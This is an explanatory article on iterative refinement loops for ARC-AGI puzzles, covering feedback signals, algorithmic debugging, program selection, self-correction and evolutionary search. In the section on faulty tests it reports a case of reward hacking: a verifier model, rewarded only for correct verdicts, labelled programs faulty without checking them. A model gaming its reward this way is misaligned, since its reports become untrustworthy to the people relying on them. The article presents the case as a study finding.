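# Iterative refinement loops in AI reasoning: how they work and whether they amount to general reasoning

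## The puzzles, the programs and the basic loop

In a refinement loop, a computer system proposes a solution to a single task, tests it, and uses the result to produce a better one, repeating this until the solution passes or the budget runs out. Programmers have always worked roughly like this, but in AI the idea came to prominence through the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI), a set of coloured-grid puzzles that the researcher François Chollet designed so that memorised answers would not help. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet co-founded with Mike Knoop, runs yearly contests on these puzzles. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), the report on the 2025 contest, named the refinement loop the defining theme of that year. The 2025 winner solved 24.03% of the hidden puzzles in the second generation of the benchmark. The 2026 winner solved 91.25%,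 according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

Chollet meant the puzzles as a test of general intelligence, which he defined carefully. The rise in scores therefore raises the question of whether a system that proposes, tests and revises answers is reasoning in a general way or has only become very good at searching. The answer depends largely on what feedback each test returns, how many tries the system gets, and how much the model inside it had already learned.

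### What the puzzles ask for

A task in the first two generations, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, consists of a few solved examples and one or more unsolved ones. Each solved example, or demonstration pair, shows an input grid and the output grid that an unstated rule produces from it. Grids measure at most 30 by 30 cells, and each cell holds one of ten values, which people see as colours and programs handle as digits. The median task has three demonstration pairs. The test-taker has to infer the rule from them and then build the whole output grid for a new input, including its height and width. One wrong cell makes the answer wrong. The test-taker gets two attempts at each test input.

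Every task follows its own rule, and the rules assume only knowledge that small children have: objects persist and bump into each other, some things pursue goals, small quantities can be counted, and shapes have insides and symmetries. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format but makes the rules harder, mostly by combining several in one task. In one example, the solver must crop the grid to a framed area, rescale the coloured objects and fit each into the hole that matches its shape. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025) tested candidate tasks on 407 members of the public and kept for evaluation only those that at least two people had solved. People took 2.7 minutes per task on average.

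The tasks come in sets that differ in who has had access to them. Anyone can download the public sets. The private set stays on the servers of Kaggle, the competition platform that hosts the contest, where entries run without an internet connection. The semi-private set is for testing commercial models, which run on their owners' machines. The foundation has to send the puzzles to those machines and cannot rule out a leak afterward. ARC-AGI-1 has 400 public training tasks, 400 public evaluation tasks, 100 semi-private tasks and 100 private tasks, while ARC-AGI-2 has 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks. Even a fully hidden set becomes a less reliable test with repeated use, because each score reveals a little about its tasks. Chollet and colleagues estimate that contestants received some 10,000 scores on the 100 private ARC-AGI-1 tasks between 2020 and 2024.

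The third generation, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the static puzzles with turn-based games on a 64 by 64 grid. The foundation explains in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that the player gets no instructions or stated goal and has to learn by playing how the game works and what counts as winning.

### Intelligence as efficiency, and why cost matters

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the paper that introduced the puzzles, Chollet defines the intelligence of a system as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". The measure accounts for what the system knew at the outset (its priors), how much practice it had (its experience), and how hard it is to get from that practice to the new situations (generalisation difficulty). If two systems have similar priors and the same amount of practice on tasks they weren't told about in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.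 Skill alone doesn't demonstrate intelligence under this definition, because a developer can give a system almost any level of skill with enough training data or hand-written knowledge.

Chollet wanted this definition to be one that people could measure against, and he did not claim it was the only true one. He expected that a machine that solved ARC as well as people do could learn a wide range of human tasks from a few demonstrations. He called that expectation highly speculative, since the puzzles might have unforeseen shortcuts.

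If intelligence is efficiency, a score should be reported with its cost. Cost also matters because a system that searches can raise its score by searching longer. In *ARC Prize 2024*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) concluded that a score belongs to a method together with a compute budget, never to the method alone. They estimated that a program-writing method then scoring in the low forties would reach 85% on ARC-AGI-1 if it generated, tested and debugged about 100 million programs per task, which would cost millions of dollars for 100 tasks. A preview version of OpenAI's o3 model showed the effect in practice in late 2024, when it scored 76% on the semi-private set at an estimated $200 per task and 88% at an estimated $20,000 per task.

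ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accordingly plots each system by cost per task as well as by score. Costs vary enormously. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger) describes a 2026 program with no neural network that solves 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation tasks at $0.000035 per task. Whether that result is worse than a much higher score at several dollars per task depends on what one wants to know.

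### The model and the software around it

Most of the loops in this field call a language model. This is a neural network that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict what comes next. The network is a long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, and training is the process that sets them. A trained model can continue any text, so a request for a Python program gets a Python program in return, sometimes a correct one. The base model is the language model that a loop calls, considered apart from the loop. (ARC Prize's leaderboard uses "base LLM" more narrowly, for a model that answers in a single pass without extended reasoning.)

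Reasoning models write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Its length varies widely. On one ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens, the word fragments in which models read and write, while Gemini 3 Deep Think, a heavier reasoning system from the same family, used 138,000. In the 2025 report, Chollet and colleagues interpret a chain of thought as a program in ordinary language. They also quote passages in which a model writes that its current answer fails one of the puzzle's conditions and then goes back over it. This is already a kind of loop inside the model, but the model checks its work by writing more text, and the check can contain the same mistake as the answer. A loop outside the model can run the candidate program and compare the grids cell by cell.

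That outside part is the harness, the software that composes the text a base model receives, runs the tools the model calls, stores any necessary data and handles the output. Harnesses differ in seemingly minor ways. The standard one in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lets a model carry forward notes it selects. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) used a harness that retained the model's earlier reasoning and condensed the history when it grew too long, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled with no change to its weights. A published score for a loop therefore measures the base model and harness together, and separating their contributions requires a further experiment.

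### The loop, step by step

Chollet and colleagues define a refinement loop as a procedure that repeatedly transforms one program, or one version of a model, into a slightly better one using a feedback signal, working on each task separately. The program or answer being tested is the candidate, the verifier carries out the test, and the feedback signal is the information the test returns. In grid puzzles, the correct outputs for the demonstration inputs are known, so a verifier can run the candidate on those inputs and compare the results.

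1. Propose one or more candidate programs on the basis of the demonstration pairs.
2. Run each candidate on every demonstration input.
3. Score each candidate by comparing its outputs with the correct ones, and record where they differ.
4. Revise the most promising candidates in the light of their errors, and return to step 2.
5. Stop when a candidate reproduces every demonstration pair, or when the time or money is gone.
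6. Submit the grid that the best candidate produces from the test input. A second candidate can supply the second attempt.

ARC Prize (2025) describes the same cycle in two evolutionary systems from that year's contest. In the explore phase, the systems generate many candidate programs, and in the verify phase, they check them. They repeat both phases until a program is right on all the demonstration pairs.

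The simplest score is the share of demonstration pairs that a candidate reproduces exactly. Call the pairs (*x*₁, *y*₁) to (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ), and let *p*(*x*) be the grid that candidate *p* produces from input *x*. Then

$$s(p) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\,p(x_i) = y_i\,\right]$$

where the term in brackets counts as 1 if every cell matches and as 0 otherwise. With three pairs the score can take only four values. That is not much for a model to go on, and a loop can return the wrong cells, or the error message if the program crashed, along with the number.

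The loop does not use the correct test output. Under the 2019 paper's rules, the only feedback a test-taker receives is whether a submitted answer is right or wrong. Before submission, all of the loop's feedback comes from the demonstration pairs, which stand in for the test.

### Three rounds on an invented puzzle

Here is a puzzle much smaller than a real one. Zero stands for an empty cell and the other digits for colours.

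```
          Pair A      Pair B      Pair C      Test

input     0 2 0       3 0 0       2 0 4       0 5 0
          0 0 0       3 0 0       0 0 5       0 2 0
          0 0 0       0 0 0       0 0 0       0 0 0

output    0 0 0       0 0 0       0 0 4         ?
          0 0 0       3 0 0       0 0 5
          0 2 0       3 0 0       2 0 0
```

Things seem to fall. In the first round the model proposes a program that sends every coloured cell to the bottom row of its column:

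```python
def solve(grid):
    out = [[0] * len(row) for row in grid]
    for row in grid:
        for c, colour in enumerate(row):
            if colour != 0:
                out[-1][c] = colour
    return out
```

The harness runs the program. Pair A is correct. In pair B, both 3s land on the same cell and one is lost, so the feedback says that row 2, column 1 is 0 and should be 3. Pair C has three wrong cells, all in the third column, where the 4 and the 5 have collided in the same way. The score is 1/3.

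The error in pair B shows that cells should pile up on one another. The second program therefore works through each column from the bottom and keeps track of the lowest free cell. It now gets pairs A and B right, for a score of 2/3. Pair C still has three wrong cells because the 4 and the 5 have both dropped one row too far. That is as many wrong cells as the first program had on this pair, although the second program is closer to the rule.

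In pair C the 5 ought to have stayed in mid-air with the 4 resting on top of it. No other colour in the examples floats like that. The third program is the second with two lines added:

```python
def solve(grid):
    out = [[0] * len(row) for row in grid]
    for c in range(len(grid[0])):
        free = len(grid) - 1
        for r in reversed(range(len(grid))):
            colour = grid[r][c]
            if colour == 5:      # added in round 3
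                free = r         # added in round 3
            if colour != 0:
                out[free][c] = colour
                free -= 1
    return out
```

All three pairs match, so the score is 1 and the loop stops. On the test input, this program leaves the 5 in the top row and drops the 2 to the bottom.

The program may still be wrong. A different repair in round three could leave any column containing a 5 unchanged. That program also scores 1, but it leaves the 2 in the test input where it was. Both programs fit the demonstration pairs, so a loop that found the wrong one first would stop there. A carefully designed loop collects several programs that fit and uses both attempts. Chollet originally allowed three attempts per test input, partly to cover tasks that were slightly ambiguous in this way. In the 2019 paper, he also warned against breaking ties by choosing the simplest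 program that fits the examples, because he did not expect it to reliably be the one that generalises.

### One program for one task

Read loosely, the definition of a refinement loop also covers the ordinary training of a neural network, which after all turns one version of a model into a slightly better one on the basis of an error signal, millions of times over. The qualification "per task" is what separates them. Ordinary training looks for one set of weights *θ* that does well across a large collection of tasks *T*:

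$$\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_{t \in T} L(\theta, t)$$

where *L* is the error on task *t*. A refinement loop waits until a particular task *t* arrives and then looks for one program that fits it:

$$p_t^{*} = \arg\max_{p} \; s_t(p)$$

The developer trains the model once, before the test, and then freezes it. The loop starts over on each puzzle, and the program it produces usually works only on that puzzle. The falling-cells program above, for example, would not solve a puzzle about symmetry.

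Real systems mix the two. In test-time training, a network that has already gone through ordinary training adjusts its weights again on the current puzzle's demonstration pairs, which produces a slightly different network for every task. Chollet and colleagues count this as a refinement loop in which the weights are the program. A loop that calls a language model also relies on ordinary training, which produced the model that generates its proposals. A model that had learned nothing about falling objects in training would have needed many more than three rounds on the invented puzzle, if it solved it at all.

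Chollet's 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence* distinguishes an "intelligent system" from the "skill programs" it generates. The system generates a skill program for a task, receives a score and some feedback, and updates itself. The program captures a fixed skill, and any intelligence belongs to the system that generated it. For a refinement loop, this means judging the base model and the harness, along with everything they used to produce the final short Python function, rather than the function itself.

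### From brute force to refinement

The same paper sketched how a machine might solve the puzzles by defining a small programming language of grid operations, generating programs that turn the demonstration inputs into their outputs, and submitting the results of the three most plausible programs. The sketch included no way to use a failed program to improve the next one. The first contest, in 2020, went to an entrant called icecuber, who solved 20% of the private tasks by brute-force search over combinations of hand-written operations. That year's entries together solved 49%, which suggested that exhaustive search could solve about half the tasks, and Chollet and colleagues designed ARC-AGI-2 to resist it. The best individual score on the original benchmark had risen only to 33% by the time the 2024 contest opened. Ryan Greenblatt then had the language model GPT-4o write thousands of Python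 programs per task and debug the most promising. This reached 43% on the semi-private set, where GPT-4o scored 5% when asked directly for the answer. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of debugging from the effect of having thousands of tries. Test-time training won the 2024 prize with 53.5% on the private set.

In 2025 the contest moved to ARC-AGI-2, scores collapsed and partly recovered, and ARC Prize headed its review "Year of the Refinement Loop". EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won the first Grand Prize, for passing 85% on the private set, a year later with the 91.25% result. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another of that year's top systems, which shows how the loop has developed. Several independent coding agents write and test transformation programs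 in separate workspaces, and a refiner then inspects their solutions and revises the candidate outputs. The system runs offline on four graphics processors within twelve hours, and it scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. Frieder attributes this result to many complementary choices in design, inference and training rather than to any single component.

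## The feedback signal: what a test tells the loop and where it misleads

In the invented puzzle, the model could repair its first program because the harness listed the cells the program got wrong. The list showed what the program had done when it ran, but added nothing about the rule, since the correct grids were already in the prompt. Without such feedback, a model has to predict what its own code does, and it may predict wrongly. Feedback signals differ in how much of a program's behaviour they report and in how reliable they are.

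### From a bare failure to a list of wrong cells

A test that returns only pass or fail gives the least information, and after a failure the model still has to find out what is wrong. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) measured the effect of this minimal feedback. The study gave ten coding agents, language models that edit and run code on their own, chains of 20 requests on real open-source projects and checked each request with tests the agents could not see. Without feedback from these tests, the agents completed 51% of the chains on average. Telling them that verification had failed and allowing one round of repair raised this to 59%. Restarting on the same code without the message did not help, so the gain came from the message. However, an agent that isn't told what is broken can easily break something else, and the share of chains in which a passing test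 later failed rose by 3 to 9 percentage points.

Repeating the message soon stops paying. When Cuadron and Gupta kept rejecting failed repairs by GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3, the share of mistakes repaired rose from 30% to between 54% and 59% over eight rounds, and no round after the fourth added more than 3 points. Naming the failing tests once achieved about as much as three rounds of bare rejection. (The paper is inconsistent about the size of the effect across models. Its introduction puts repairs after one bare message at a tenth to a third of mistakes, and a later section at a third to a half.)

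The share of demonstration pairs a candidate program reproduces is mainly useful to the harness, which can use it to rank candidates and decide which to revise. Counting correct cells gives a finer scale, but it can mislead. If a rule changes 10 cells of a 30 by 30 grid, a program that returns the input unchanged gets 98.9% of the cells right while implementing none of the rule.

A list of wrong cells, with the value found and the value expected, lets the model guess at a cause, such as the collisions in the invented puzzle. (For an agent learning a game, recorded observations can take the place of the correct grids.) The list doesn't show which step of the program produced the error. That hardly matters in ten lines of Python, but it matters a good deal in a program that cuts a grid into regions, takes a pattern from one, and redraws it according to another region.

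### Algorithmic debugging: tracing an error to one step

An execution trace records the steps between input and output. Qiu, Zou and colleagues return such a trace to the model in *Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), using a method Ehud Shapiro devised in 1982 to find errors in logic programs. The model writes its candidate programs in Prolog, where programs consist of rules of the form "H holds if B₁ and B₂ hold". Prolog answers a query by replacing it with the conditions of a matching rule, then replacing those conditions in turn until it reaches facts.

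Here is a version of their own small example. Four towns lie in a row, with roads from a to b, from b to c and from c to d. One town should count as reachable from another if any sequence of roads leads there. The model has written:

```prolog
reach(X, Y) :- road(X, Y).
reach(X, Y) :- road(X, Z), road(Z, Y).
```

The program fails to find that d is reachable from a. To locate the error, a separate program runs the candidate and records its derivation tree, which shows each goal, the values that went in and came out, and the subgoals it depended on:

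```
reach(a, d)                  fails, but should hold
|-- rule 1:  road(a, d)      fails, correctly
|-- rule 2:  road(a, b)      holds, correctly
             road(b, d)      fails, correctly
```

The model then looks for the suspicious judgement by going down the tree and checking whether each result is what the intended rule requires. Let *M* be the set of statements that are true under the intended rule. Shapiro's criterion for a false result is that a step deriving *H* from *B*₁, …, *B*ₖ is faulty when every *Bᵢ* is in *M* and *H* is not, because true conditions have led to a false conclusion. Here the program instead fails to derive a statement in *M*, so the model has to find the rule that should have produced it. All three results about roads are correct, so the fault lies in the second rule, which requires a direct road from b to d.

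The model then makes one change, replacing `road(Z, Y)` with `reach(Z, Y)`. The rule now calls itself and works for any number of towns. A model given only the missing answer might have added a rule for journeys of three roads, which would pass the same test but fail on a row of five towns.

Shapiro's method relies on an oracle that knows *M*. Nobody can supply *M* for an ARC puzzle, so Qiu and colleagues have the language model judge the steps as well, and its judgements are guesses. The demonstration pairs are still the actual test. If the revised program reproduces them all, the loop stops. Otherwise it keeps the two best-scoring programs and tries again, for up to nine repairs. Eight such loops run in parallel, and a vote over their final programs picks the two answers. In one ARC-AGI-2 task, the first program used the columns of some marker shapes to decide where to draw copies of a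 pattern. The second counted the markers and drew that many copies side by side. The repair kept the general plan, which was to split the grid into four regions and read the pattern and colours from three of them.

To isolate the value of the tree, Qiu and colleagues compared it with repair from wrong outputs, test results and error messages alone. The figures are percentages of tasks solved, within two attempts in the case of ARC-AGI-2:

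| Task set and model or language | First program | Repair from outputs and errors | Repair with derivation tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 public, Gemini 3 Flash, Prolog | 34.0 | 49.2 | 56.7 |
| ARC-AGI-2 public, Gemini 3 Pro, Prolog | 31.1 | 43.3 | 53.3 |
| I-RAVEN-X, Prolog | 34.0 | 39.6 | 88.6 |
| I-RAVEN-X, Python | 64.0 | 81.6 | – |

On ARC-AGI-2, the tree added 7.5 points for one model and 10 for the other, well above the variation of about one point between repeated runs of the full method. GPT-5.5 went from 85% on its first programs to 98.33% with the full method, but there is no matching run with ordinary feedback, so the tree's share of that gain is unknown. The last two rows show results on I-RAVEN-X, a set of intelligence-test matrix puzzles in symbolic form. The tree more than doubled the Prolog score there, but Python programs with ordinary feedback came within 7 points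 of the improved score. The tree may therefore have helped partly by compensating for how badly models write Prolog. All the ARC-AGI-2 runs used Prolog, so a loop that writes Python might gain less from the tree.

### Written diagnoses

A critique in words can carry more than any trace, since it can name the cause of an error and propose a remedy. It can also be wrong. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a model called Arbiter to criticise programs written for programming contests. Arbiter reads the problem and the program, runs tests of its own devising, and returns a verdict, a written diagnosis and a small generator program whose output should make the candidate fail. Two other models then revised faulty programs with different parts of this feedback. The table gives the average score, out of 100, of the best of up to eight further submissions:

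| Feedback to the reviser | Qwen3.6-35B, medium | Qwen3.6-35B, hard | GPT-OSS-120B, medium | GPT-OSS-120B, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting programs) | 52.4 | 9.5 | 62.8 | 12.8 |
| Previous code only | 59.8 | 16.6 | 81.6 | 28.5 |
| Official verdict and score | 64.7 | 17.4 | 86.0 | 35.5 |
| Arbiter's verdict and counterexample | 65.9 | 13.4 | 84.1 | 35.8 |
| Arbiter's verdict and diagnosis | 69.0 | 20.1 | 89.2 | 39.1 |
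| All three parts | 67.7 | 19.3 | 88.6 | 38.3 |

The diagnosis helped more than the counterexample in every column, and adding the counterexample to it gave no further improvement. That may be partly because the reviser received the generator's source code and had to work out the failing input from it. The comparison with the official verdict also favors Arbiter, because its reviews used computing time that the other condition did not.

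The counterexample can also be used to check the critic. Three competitive programmers reviewed 400 of Arbiter's diagnoses. Among programs that compiled, the accompanying input broke the candidate in 71.6% of cases where the diagnosis was correct and in 10.3% where it was wrong or empty. A harness that can check such inputs can therefore discount many bad critiques before a reviser acts on them.

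### Why a program that fits may still be wrong

All of this feedback helps a loop reach a program that reproduces the demonstration pairs but, as in the invented puzzle, a wrong program can fit them too. Suppose a loop generates 1,000 candidates, of which 10 contain the right rule. Those 10 fit the pairs. If 5% of the 990 wrong candidates fit as well, the share of right programs among those that fit is

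$$\frac{10}{10 + 0.05 \times 990} = \frac{10}{59.5} \approx 17\%$$

The test eliminated 94% of the candidates and was always correct about whether a program fits. But a loop that randomly picks one of the fitting programs to submit will still be wrong five times in six.

A better base model raises the share of right programs among those that fit the examples. If it produces 100 right candidates instead of 10, and 5% of the wrong ones still fit, the share rises from 17% to 69%. More examples also help. *CVeDRL* (2026), a paper on training code verifiers, models a wrong program's chance of passing *K* tests as a fixed probability raised to the power *K*. Under this model, if three example pairs let through 5% of wrong programs, each pair alone lets through 37%. With 10 right candidates, a fourth pair would then raise the share of right programs from 17% to 35%, and a fifth would raise it to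 60%.

That calculation treats the pairs as independent, and in practice they resemble one another. *MADIL* (2025) describes an ARC task in which every demonstration grid has a black background, although the rule works for any colour. A program with black written into it would pass a hundred such pairs. Refinement makes matters worse, because the loop revises wrong programs until they fit, and the share that get through is bound to rise above what it was for first drafts. Long test suites have holes as well. Deng and colleagues tested Arbiter on 1,046 contest programs that had passed all the standard tests before another user found an input that broke them. (A proof checker is different, since a proof that passes does establish the theorem as stated.)

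An ARC solver can also use the test input as evidence. A program that crashes on that input, or can't find the objects it needs there, is wrong even if it fits all the training examples. Outside ARC, a solver can sometimes get more examples. In *CodeARC* (2025), a benchmark in which models reconstruct a hidden function, models can test the function on inputs they choose. One model's program passed all the given examples but failed on a list with elements of an unusual type, because the hidden function raised an error and the program did not. The model used that counterexample to correct the program. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026) treats choosing inputs as a problem of experiment design, using probabilities over the programs that remain possible. Its method improved accuracy on CodeARC by up to 22 points over the language model alone. ARC's static puzzles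 don't let a solver request more examples, so a loop has to choose among the fitting programs it has.

### Choosing among the programs that fit

The ten right programs in the calculation all produce the same test grid, while the fifty wrong ones may disagree with one another. If no more than nine wrong programs agree on any one grid, a vote over test outputs picks the right answer, even though only 17% of the programs are right. With two attempts, the right grid only has to be among the two with the most votes.

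*Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis* (2025) also lets programs vote that fit only some of the pairs. Each distinct output *g* receives the weight

$$w(g) = n(g) + c \cdot \bar{a}(g)$$

where *n*(*g*) is the number of programs that produced it, *ā*(*g*) is their mean accuracy on the demonstration pairs, and *c* sets how much accuracy counts. The two heaviest outputs become the two attempts.

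Deng and colleagues compared ways of choosing among programs written by a Qwen3 model for LiveCodeBench, a set of contest programming problems. A random choice from 64 programs was right 66.2% of the time, while a method that favours programs whose outputs agree with the others' was right 70.0% of the time. Using one verdict from Arbiter on each program gave 82.6%, and a perfect chooser would have reached 86.3%. However, these last two figures come from a newly generated pool, and Arbiter used a different amount of computing.

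Another way to break ties is to prefer the shorter program. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) sets out the theoretical case, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff. If shorter programs start with a higher probability, the total expected error of one's predictions stays within a bound set by the length of the shortest program that generates the data. Preferring shorter programs rules out one that merely stores the demonstration outputs, because such a program is long. It helps less in choosing between two sensible rules. In the invented puzzle, the program that lets cells rest on a 5 and the one that freezes any column containing a 5 differ by about a line, and which is shorter depends on the operations the language provides. MADIL uses description length to guide its whole search, and a network can also be trained to minimise it. But Solomonoff's bound concerns total error over a long series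 of observations, so we can't use it to calculate how many more puzzles a loop would solve by preferring shorter programs when it has only three examples.

Voting fails when wrong candidates share a misunderstanding, which is common when a few similar models wrote them all. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a solver built to deal with this. Three commercial models produce up to 29 candidate answers by reasoning in text, working from pictures of the grids, or writing code. GPT-5.2 then reads all the reasoning together and picks a first choice, which gets two points, and a second, which gets one. It does this three times, and the solver submits the two grids with the most points as its two attempts.

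On the 167 test grids of the public ARC-AGI-2 set, this judging solved 7 more than a vote would have, for 13% of the total cost. In one task, 12 candidates gave the same wrong grid, 8 gave another wrong grid, and only one was right. According to the judge's written reasoning, the candidates shared the main mechanism but differed over what happens at the edge of the grid. The judge used the two attempts to cover both possibilities.

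The pool contained a correct answer for 144 of the 167 grids. Voting would have picked it for 120 and the judges picked it for 127, so judging recovered less than a third of the 24 correct answers that voting would have missed. These figures come from a single run. In one of the failures, the demonstrations show water flowing downward, but the test adds walls, which none of the demonstrations include. The judges dismissed the few candidates that handled walls, treating them as outliers. They could not have settled that case from the demonstrations alone, even by reading the reasoning more carefully.

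### When the model is its own test

Some loops have no outside test, so the model reviews and revises its own answer. *From Hallucination to Structure Snowballing* (2026) recounts the early history of these loops. In Self-Refine (2023), a model wrote feedback on its answer and revised it in cycles. In Reflexion (2023), an agent wrote a reflection after each failed attempt and kept it in memory for the next. Researchers soon found that models had more trouble finding their reasoning errors than fixing them. Without an outside signal, models often failed to correct these errors and sometimes did worse on the second pass.

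Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, tested 29 open-weight models on three sets of questions and tracked answers in both directions. Let *a* be the share of first answers that are correct, *R* the share of wrong answers that revision repairs, and *H* the share of correct answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

$$\Delta = (1-a)R - aH$$

so revision pays only when *a* is below *R*/(*R* + *H*). Two of Zhang's cases show how much depends on the starting point. Llama 3.1 8B repaired 35% of its wrong answers to school arithmetic problems and spoiled 19% of its correct ones. It had started at 17% correct, far below the break-even point of 65%, and gained 25.5 points. Llama 3.1 70B also repaired 35% of its wrong answers, on yes-or-no questions about a text, and spoiled only 5%. But it had started at 89%, just above its break-even point of 87%, and lost about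 a point. Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 models on the yes-or-no questions and in 10 of 28 on the arithmetic. A stronger model therefore needs to be much more careful about what it changes.

Self-correction works better where answers are easy to check. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) gave five models logical formulas and asked for true-or-false values that would satisfy them. Such values are hard to find but easy to check. A second pass removed 66% of the errors on average and turned correct answers into wrong ones in at most 2.1% of cases. On broader reasoning and expert-knowledge questions, the gains were mostly smaller, and the rate of correct answers made wrong reached 13%. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns and scored lower as a result.

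For code, too, a model's size or release date doesn't determine whether it can revise or judge work reliably without feedback. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, eight revisions with no feedback lowered Qwen3.6-35B's average on the easier problems from 69.5 to 52.4 but raised GPT-OSS-120B's from 73.8 to 88.1. Cuadron and Gupta asked ten 2026 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, whether finished changes to a software project were correct. The models were right 53% of the time, when guessing would score 50%. Seven accepted at least 77% of the wrong code, and the three stricter ones rejected 41% to 58% of the correct code. Yet Claude Opus 4.8, one of those ten, judged contest programs correctly in 95% of the easier cases and 82% of the harder ones in Deng and colleagues' tests, where answering "wrong" every time would have scored 67%. A contest problem states everything the program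 has to do, whereas a change to a large project can break behaviour that the request never mentioned. The early finding therefore no longer holds in general, but it still holds where the model cannot easily work out what a correct answer would look like.

### Early wrong ideas and faulty tests

Even accurate feedback may not correct an early mistake. Each revision starts from the previous program, and a model that has misread the puzzle tends to patch a program built on that misreading. Land tried having a first pass write hints for a second, but dropped the idea because the candidates became too similar. This was an observation made during development, without a comparison at equal cost. In tests by Qiu and colleagues, the ARC-AGI-2 score rose from 3.75% to 5% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired its own first programs, and from 27.92% to 42.92% when it repaired programs by Gemini 3 Pro. The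 same model received the same kind of feedback in both cases, which suggests that repair works when a program is already close to the right idea and seldom succeeds from a bad one. This is a good reason to run several loops from different starting points, as Qiu and colleagues do, instead of one long loop.

A loop can also fit the demonstration pairs too closely. A program that stores the three demonstration outputs and returns the one that belongs to the input scores 1 on those pairs but is useless on the test input. The harness can guard against this by showing the model two pairs and checking the program on the third, though this leaves the model with a third less evidence to work from.

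The clearest documented case of a misleading signal comes from training Arbiter, a verifier. In a trial run, Deng and colleagues rewarded it only for correct verdicts. Since 85% of the training programs were faulty, it could get most of the reward by calling programs faulty without examining them. Its reward rose, its use of tools fell from 4.9 calls per program to less than one, and its accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The final version receives only 0.05 for a correct verdict of "faulty" and 0.75 for an input that breaks the program. A correct verdict of "accepted" still gets the full reward without evidence, because a failed search for a counterexample cannot prove that a program is correct.

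## Evolutionary search over candidate programs

A loop that keeps revising a single program rarely moves beyond that program's original idea. Evolutionary search works on many programs at once. It scores them all, picks the better ones as parents, has a language model revise or combine them, and scores the results. It therefore uses some of its compute to generate new programs, any of which may contain a better idea, and some to improve programs that already look promising. Knowing how well new programs perform without revision helps in judging whether the revision is worth the compute.

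### Sampling thousands of programs

Ryan Greenblatt's system for ARC-AGI-1 came close to pure sampling. *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024) explains that the model wrote about 5,000 Python programs for each puzzle, working from pictures of the grids, several text versions of them, and hand-written examples of step-by-step reasoning. The harness ran every program on the demonstration pairs, chose the 12 most promising, and showed GPT-4o their outputs. GPT-4o then wrote about 3,000 revisions in total. Greenblatt used only one round of revision because he thought more samples would be a better use of money than more debugging. The system chose its answers by a vote among the programs that fit every pair.

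On 100 public evaluation tasks, the first drafts alone solved 37% and the full system solved 50%. Without revision, accuracy rose by about 3 points each time the number of samples doubled. A little probability makes sense of this. If a model writes a correct program with probability *q* on each independent try, the chance that at least one of *k* tries is correct is

$$P(k) = 1 - (1-q)^k$$

If *q* is one in a thousand, 100 tries have about a 10% chance of finding a solution, and 1,000 tries have about a 63% chance. Puzzles differ enormously in *q*, and each doubling of *k* makes another group of them likely to be solved. More sampling keeps helping, but it soon takes a great deal of compute.

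By that trend, spending the 3,000 revision calls on more first drafts would have added about 2 points, whereas revision added 13. Greenblatt estimated that sampling alone would have needed about 100,000 programs to reach 50%, compared with the 8,000 the system used, though this extrapolates well beyond the numbers tried. Revision added only 6 points on the easier training tasks, but on both sets it solved roughly a fifth of the tasks that sampling had left unsolved.

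### From one round of revision to many generations

Evolutionary search repeats the revision step and lets successful revisions become parents themselves. In outline:

```
evolve(task):
    population = N programs the model writes from the demonstration pairs
    score every program in population
    repeat up to G times:
        if some program reproduces every pair: stop
        parents = the k best programs in population
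        for each parent:
            show the model the parent's code, its outputs
                and the cells it got wrong
            ask for m revised programs
        score the new programs and add them to population
    return the two best programs whose test outputs differ
```

The search writes at most *N* + *Gkm* programs. Under a fixed budget, a call that produces a first draft is a call that can't pay for a revision, and most of the settings come down to this choice:

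| Setting | For more variety | For faster improvement of the current best |
|---|---|---|
| First drafts (*N*) | Many, since each may contain a new idea | Few, which leaves more calls for revision |
| Parents (*k*) | Many, so that a low-scoring program with an unusual idea survives | Few, so that the best programs get most of the revisions |
| Generations (*G*) | Few large ones | Many small ones |
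| Programs shown in one revision prompt | Several with different strengths | One, with its errors in detail |
| Separate populations ("islands") | Several, with little or no exchange | One |

A search that favors improvement too heavily fills up with near-copies of one program, while one that favors variety too heavily never repairs programs whose output is wrong by only a cell or two. Some systems get variety more efficiently by asking the model for it directly. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve produces one descendant at a time, whereas *TurboEvolve* (2026) has the model write several distinct programs in one response and adjusts the number for each island.

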